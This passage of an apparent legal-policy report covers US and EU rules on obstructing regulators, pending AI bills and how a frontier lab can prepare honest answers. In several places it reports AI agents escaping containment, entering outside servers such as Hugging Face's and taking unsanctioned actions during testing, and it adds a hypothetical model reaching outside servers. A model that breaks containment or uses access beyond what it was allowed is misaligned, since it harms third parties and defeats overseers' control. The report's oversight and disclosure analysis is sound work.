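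Once an agency has opened a formal proceeding, leaving out the bad trials could be a crime even if nobody told an outright lie, because for section 1505, acting "corruptly" includes making misleading statements or withholding documents for an improper purpose.

Section 1519 applies even before an investigation begins, if somebody destroys records because they expect one. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had not broken this law, because it covers only things that record or preserve information. Test logs clearly qualify. A deleted version of a model might too, since investigators could have run it to learn how it behaved, but that argument is less certain.

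These laws protect federal agencies. Lying to a state office normally falls under state law, which can also make it a crime. In New York, for example, knowingly filing a false document with a public office is an offence, so someone who signs a false ownership statement could face a much heavier penalty than $1,000 a day.

### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

Refusing to answer a voluntary question is not an offence, so an agency needs a way to compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, asking about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. The Justice Department can issue similar demands in antitrust investigations and in cases about fraud against the government.

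A company usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company normally faces punishment only if it disobeys the court. This is much safer for a company with a genuine objection than the EU procedure, in which it may have to risk a fine before a judge hears its argument. It also lets a company with no good objection delay complying.

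Courts usually enforce these demands if the agency has authority to investigate, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law. The FTC's demands must still relate to its own powers. It could ask whether the example lab deceived customers about safety, but not use a consumer protection demand to check compliance with the EU's rules.

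State attorneys general have their own subpoena power, which partly fills the gap in the frontier-AI laws. If California's attorney general suspected that the example lab's published summary hid the bad trials, the office could subpoena the underlying records. At least some of that evidence should exist, because all three frontier-AI laws require developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted version of anything they redact. It is less clear that a subpoena could compel the lab to let state experts run experiments on the model. An attorney general could ask for stored weights as a record, but the lab would have strong security objections.

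A company's defences also differ from those in Europe. Under US law, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees do. But US law protects confidential legal advice from in-house lawyers, which EU competition law does not, so the FTC might be unable to obtain the engineers' frank memo to the lab's head of legal. That protection would not cover the facts in the memo, and the FTC could still ask the engineers what happened.

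### The voluntary federal framework

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 established a framework under which companies may give the government their most advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the framework as voluntary. Companies that decline face no fine, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

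The government also used other means to stop a release that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

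A lab deciding whether to decline a test has to consider what officials might do next, though it would go too far to conclude that the government will punish every lab that declines. If the example lab lost half its sales for 19 days, the length of the Anthropic withdrawal, it would lose about €520 million, close to its maximum fine of €600 million under Article 101 of the AI Act. No agency would have had to prove that the lab obstructed anyone.

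This kind of pressure is effective but hard to predict. A request from the European Commission states the maximum fine, but a lab that receives an informal request from Washington may not know whether it will be penalized for refusing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A lab could challenge an export restriction, but its competitors could keep selling while it waited.

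Voluntary answers also carry a risk, because section 1001 applies to them. Export law separately bans false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The department can also deny a violator the right to export. A lab with doubts about a question is safer openly declining to answer than giving a vague answer that officials may later call false.

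### Penalties in the pending bills

Several bills in Congress would replace the voluntary arrangement with penalties for refusing. They differ in what a developer would have to hand over:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.
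- Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give model weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would require transparency reports and incident reports. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) sets out its penalties.
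- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced on 24 September, would create an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

The last column shows what 30 days of non-compliance could cost for a single violation:

| Bill | Penalty | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
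| Hawley-Blumenthal | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on deployment | At least $30 million |
| Warner | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available | At least $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $30 million |
| Schatz-Warner | Reportedly up to $250,000 per violation per day | Up to $7.5 million |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the toughest on refusal. Its $1 million fine is a minimum, so a court could not go below it even for a lab that refused in good faith. For the example lab, which takes in about $55 million a day, the ban on deploying the model would matter far more than the fine. The bill would come close to the US rule for medicines, under which a factory that blocks inspectors cannot sell its drugs.

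At $250,000 a day, a single violation of the Schatz-Warner bill would have to continue for more than six years before the example lab owed $600 million. The penalty could grow faster if each unanswered question counted as a separate violation. Mills describes it as a penalty for non-compliance in general, so its usefulness against obstruction would depend on what the board could order a developer to do.

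Warner's earlier bill would require access but not approval. According to King & Spalding, the agency would give the developer security guidance, but the developer could release the model without following it. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks, rather than setting a fixed computing threshold. This would include dangerous models trained with less computing power, but developers would find it harder to know whether they were covered, and a mistake could lead to fines starting at $100,000 a day.

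Section 1001 would automatically apply to answers that developers gave the new bodies, so none of these bills needs to create a new crime of lying to the federal government. The bills would mainly fill the other gap by penalizing developers that don't answer.

Supporters argue that when access is voluntary, the company decides where it ends. In a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called for mandatory, independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents with escaped models and wrote that companies had not been fully open about them. According to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens.

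Opponents worry about what developers would have to disclose. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a critic of an earlier House draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets. A safety group complained that the same draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

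The trade-secret objection is strongest against the bills that require developers to hand over weights, and much weaker against requirements to supply test results. A government store of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Testing on the developer's own servers would reduce that risk, as it would in the EU.

Congress could also weaken the law on obstruction in one respect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the June House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress removed the state bans on misleading statements without replacing them, section 1001 would still cover lies to federal officials, but not a misleading safety report that a lab published on its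 website and never sent to the government. The FTC could pursue the lab only if the report amounted to a deceptive or unfair business practice.

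## What a frontier lab should prepare before a request arrives

Obstruction can begin with ordinary record-keeping mistakes made months before a regulator's request, such as overwriting a log or losing track of which version of a model the lab tested. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed an EU representative. It also expects them to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. A lab that starts this work only when a request arrives will use up its reply period on it.

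### Who signs for what

The Commission fines the company, whoever made the mistake. Internal signatures don't change that, but they make a named person check each part of an answer before it leaves. The example lab could divide the work like this:

| Owner | Signs that | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Head of legal | The answer covers every question and openly lists anything withheld | A silent omission |
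| Head of safety research | Every test figure matches the raw records and names the model version | A wrong or misleading figure |
| Head of security | Automatic deletion is off and evaluators' accounts work at the required speed | Lost evidence or a disguised refusal |
| EU representative | It forwarded the letter the same day and holds the current documentation | A deadline that runs unnoticed |
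| Accountable executive | The answer agrees with the lab's other statements | Two authorities receiving different facts |

The accountable executive needs the power to delay a launch, and should not be the person responsible for launching on time. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had reportedly warned executives of poor monitoring during tests. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives defended the pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter. An executive with a launch date to meet has a strong reason not to mention such a warning to a regulator.

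The executive should also record when the board learned of each incident, because this is hard to recall accurately later. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions to OpenAI, including when the board's safety committee heard about the break-ins.

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider's EU representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A lab that does not keep its representative's documents up to date could therefore lose the representative and alert the Office. The example lab's Dublin sales company could take the role, but only if someone there would recognise a formal request and could reach the lawyers in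 California, where it is 1 a.m. when the Dublin office opens.

Every owner needs a deputy, especially whoever holds the electronic signature. In a lab of thirty people, one person may fill several roles, but someone other than the person who records a test figure should always check it.

### Records and systems to keep ready

The lab should keep a register that links each test result to the exact model version that produced it, so that it doesn't report March's results for May's model. For each version, the register should record a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files), the filters and system instructions, and every test, including abandoned runs and tests run by contractors. Staff should fill it in on the day of each test, because they may later forget the runs that failed.

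A statement log does the same for what the lab tells people. It covers letters to authorities, blog posts, conference talks and interviews. An entry might read:

> 12 May, system card, page 31: "The model gave no real help with cyberattacks in 108 completed trials." The head of safety research approved this statement, which is based on the May trials. It leaves out 12 excluded trials, in 2 of which the model had already given real help.

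If the lab keeps a log of the results behind each statement, it can find every statement affected when a later test changes a result. Lawyers may object that the Commission could demand the log and use it to find the lab's weakest claims. That risk is real, and it grows if the lab logs a misleading statement without correcting it, because the entry would be good evidence of intent. But most of the underlying evidence exists anyway, and a lab that finds its own errors can correct them before the Commission finds them.

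A document hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything that an inquiry may need, should start when the incident occurs rather than when a letter arrives. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, says that OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet boundary on 26 May 2026 and that he first wrote to the company on 10 August, 76 days later (Casar 2026). A lab that deleted chats after 60 days and waited for such a letter before starting a hold would have lost the first 16 days of messages.

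The hold must cover chat tools, meeting recordings, test logs, saved copies of the model and personal phones that staff use for work. Staff can't keep messages that software deletes overnight, so the security team should switch off automatic deletion, then check after the usual deletion date that an old message is still there. Data protection law limits how long a company may keep users' conversations, so the lab should keep only those from relevant accounts and restrict who can read them.

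The lab should also build its secure evaluation environment before anyone asks for it, because building one could take longer than the deadline allows. Testers may arrive in the week of a product launch, when spare computing capacity is scarce, so the environment needs reserved capacity. It also needs filters that testers can turn off and security controls that still work when logging is off. The lab's own staff should run a large test on it at full speed for a day, because a system that handles ten queries may fail at a million.

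Finally, the lab needs a rule on who commissions incident reviews, because without one it may delay repairs while lawyers decide who can write about them. Engineers should always write a factual review of what went wrong and how they fixed it, assuming the Commission will read it. They should write what they observed, such as "the alert came at 14:10 and nobody opened it until 16:30", and leave out legal conclusions such as "we were negligent". Lawyers should not remove the observations. If the incident could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a state report, an outside lawyer with a European qualification should separately commission any advice about the lab's defence, since privilege may protect that advice.

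### When several authorities ask about one incident

One incident can bring questions from several authorities. On 3 August 2026, two members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The European Commission, California's attorney general and a coalition of 15 states also wanted answers.

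When OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, Casar compared the reply with the company's blog post, its conference talk and the evaluator METR's report. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but did not say how many cases there were. The published reports showed that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing had continued each time. In their October letter, House Democrats added that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

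Casar is a critic of the company, and a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. Most of these complaints are also about silence rather than contradiction. But the AI Office could compare a reply to its own formal request in the same way.

A lab should expect somebody else to publish an account of its safety incidents that regulators can compare with its own. Hugging Face itself disclosed the break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed separate unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's agents, as the Office of Representative Casar (2026) noted in the August letter. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore slightly overstates the case in arguing that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

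Suppose that a faulty network setting lets the example lab's model connect to the internet in nine trials. In three of them, it enters a different outside company's server. A monitoring alert had come two days before anyone stopped the tests. The lab then describes the incident in four documents, including its system card, the report it publishes about a new model:

| Document | What it says | Check against the records |
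|---|---|---|
| System card | "One containment incident" | Accurate if the card explains that it counts trials with the same cause together |
| EU answer | "Nine unauthorised connections" | Accurate |
| State filing | "Three outside servers affected" | Accurate, but silent about the other six connections |
| Court pleading | "The lab had no warning" | False, because of the alert |

The lab should reconcile them by writing one dated fact sheet from the logs and comparing every document with it. The three numbers count different things, so the lab can keep them and add a sentence that connects them: "One faulty setting let the model connect to the internet in nine trials, and in three of these it entered an outside server." The pleading is wrong, so the lab must correct it in court and search the statement log for the same claim elsewhere. It should not make the documents agree by using the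 vaguest wording in all of them, since a vague answer to the Office may be incomplete.

Labs should take the same care with dates. The California broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A lab in that position could honestly say it "learned" of the incident when the alert came, when a person understood it, or when someone traced it to the lab's model. It should give all three dates, especially because state reporting deadlines may depend on them.

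The hardest conflicts arise when a legal argument that helps a lab in one case hurts it in another. A lab wants to show Brussels that it carefully assessed the risk of a model escaping, but in an American lawsuit it may want to show that nobody could have foreseen the escape. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A lab facing both cases might truthfully tell both authorities that it foresaw escapes in general but did not know about the particular flaw. Its lawyers in the two cases should agree on that wording before either files anything, even if it weakens the lab's position in one of them.

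The wording of a settlement can also matter. The state coalition says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI has described the incident as part of internal testing. If a lab accepted the word "released" in an American settlement, it would weaken its argument that the AI Act did not cover the model.

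This check should cover marketing as well. California's suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Even a true and reassuring claim can be used against a lab. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. An opponent could cite this as evidence that better monitoring would have worked in July. A lab should still publish such a result, but say when it built the monitors.

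### Staff who report to the AI Office

Since November 2025 the AI Office has run a channel for insiders who suspect a breach of the Act. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Companies that build on a model have a separate complaints channel, where they must identify themselves.

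An engineer could therefore send the Office the example lab's bad trials before the lab answers a question about them. That possibility may deter false answers more than a higher fine would, because insiders can reveal records that outside testers would never find.

Since 2 August 2026, a start date announced in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for a report they had reasonable grounds to believe was true. Staff may go to the authority without telling the employer, and a confidentiality agreement cannot take that right away. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason.

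Workers enforce these rights in national courts, so an engineer in Dublin has much clearer protection than one in California. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A whistleblower may not stay anonymous. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a fining case agrees that the Commission may disclose them under its rules on access to the file. The accused lab's outside advisers might then read a leaked memo that only four people had received, which could help identify the source. Advisers face limits on what they may see and pass on, but a careful whistleblower would still remove identifying details.

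The lab should tell staff about the Office's channel and should never try to find out who used it.

### Contact with evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

These protections mainly cover reports to authorities. A conversation with a private evaluator may not be protected, even if it concerns the same danger. Labs have good reasons to control such conversations, because they can reveal model designs, customers' data or unfixed security flaws.

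But the same controls can look like obstruction. If the Commission's testers ask an engineer how to run a model and the lab forbids her to answer, the lab may be unlawfully impeding the evaluation. Dismissing her afterwards, for any reason, could also make her colleagues afraid to answer.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, shows how hard such dismissals are to judge from outside. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the third employee, Jasmine Wang, as a program manager on the safety team.

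OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations of its policies on sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not linked the firings to METR. The company reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It suspected the employees of leaking model designs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

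The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI explained orally that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company cited Wang's access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when Wang asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

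The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, and the two sides may disagree partly about what counts as sensitive. The dismissals were also not a denial of access under the AI Act, because METR was working for OpenAI and not for the Commission. Still, a lab in the same position would find its decision easier to defend if it had a clear rule beforehand, gave its reasons in writing and let someone outside the investigated team decide. The example lab's rule might be:

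> You may report a concern to any authority without telling us. If we assign you to an evaluation, you may answer the evaluators' questions directly, but keep a copy of what you send. Ask security before sharing model weights, customers' data or another company's secrets. Security will reply within one working day. Use work accounts for this work, and turn off disappearing messages.

The rule about disappearing messages should apply only to the lab's own work with evaluators. A blanket ban could discourage someone from contacting an authority privately.

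### A 120-day rehearsal

The example lab can test its preparations by having outside consultants play the AI Office. It should label every document as an exercise and take the results seriously, because a fault that it finds and ignores could later help to prove negligence. In this rehearsal, three things go wrong:

| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 February | A request for cyberattack test results reaches the EU representative, and the lab starts a document hold |
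| 3 | 11 February | Safety researchers learn that some logs will take 25 days to restore |
| 21 | 1 March | The deadline passes |
| 22 | 2 March | The lab sends the results it has |
| 30 | 10 March | It sends the restored logs |
| 38 | 18 March | A researcher finds a wrong figure in the answer |
| 63 | 12 April | The consultants demand access to the model in two weeks, at 100 requests a minute |
| 77 | 26 April | Four weeks of testing begin |
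| 79 | 28 April | The testers complain that their account is too slow |
| 107 | 26 May | Testing ends, two days late |
| 120 | 8 June | The accountable executive signs off the repairs and reports to the board |

The lab misses its chance to get an extension because the lawyers and the researchers each assume that the other has asked for one. Checking the statement log on day 14 would show that nobody had. By day 22 it is too late to ask, so the lab should send what it has, admit that it missed the deadline and give a date for the rest. This shortens the infringement but does not erase it. Afterwards, the lab should put one lawyer in charge of every deadline.

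The wrong figure comes from a slide. The lab's answer says that the model gave real help in 2% of trials, or 3 of 150, but 100 of those trials used an older version that never gave any. For the released version, the rate is 3 of 50, or 6%. A researcher notices the error when comparing a draft system card with the register. In a real case, the Office might notice it first, from the raw logs. The lab should correct the answer in writing the next day and check the statement log for other statements that repeat the figure. From then on, a second person should recalculate every figure from the raw records before the lab sends it out.

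The evaluation account is slow because the security team set it up as an ordinary customer account, limited to 10 requests a minute. After two days the testers have made 28,800 requests, when at full speed they could have made 288,000. A usage chart would have shown the problem within an hour. The lab should lift the limit immediately, explain the cause in writing and offer two more days, since the missing requests will take about 43 hours at full speed. It should then check the account for other customer settings, and test every future account at full speed before handing it over.
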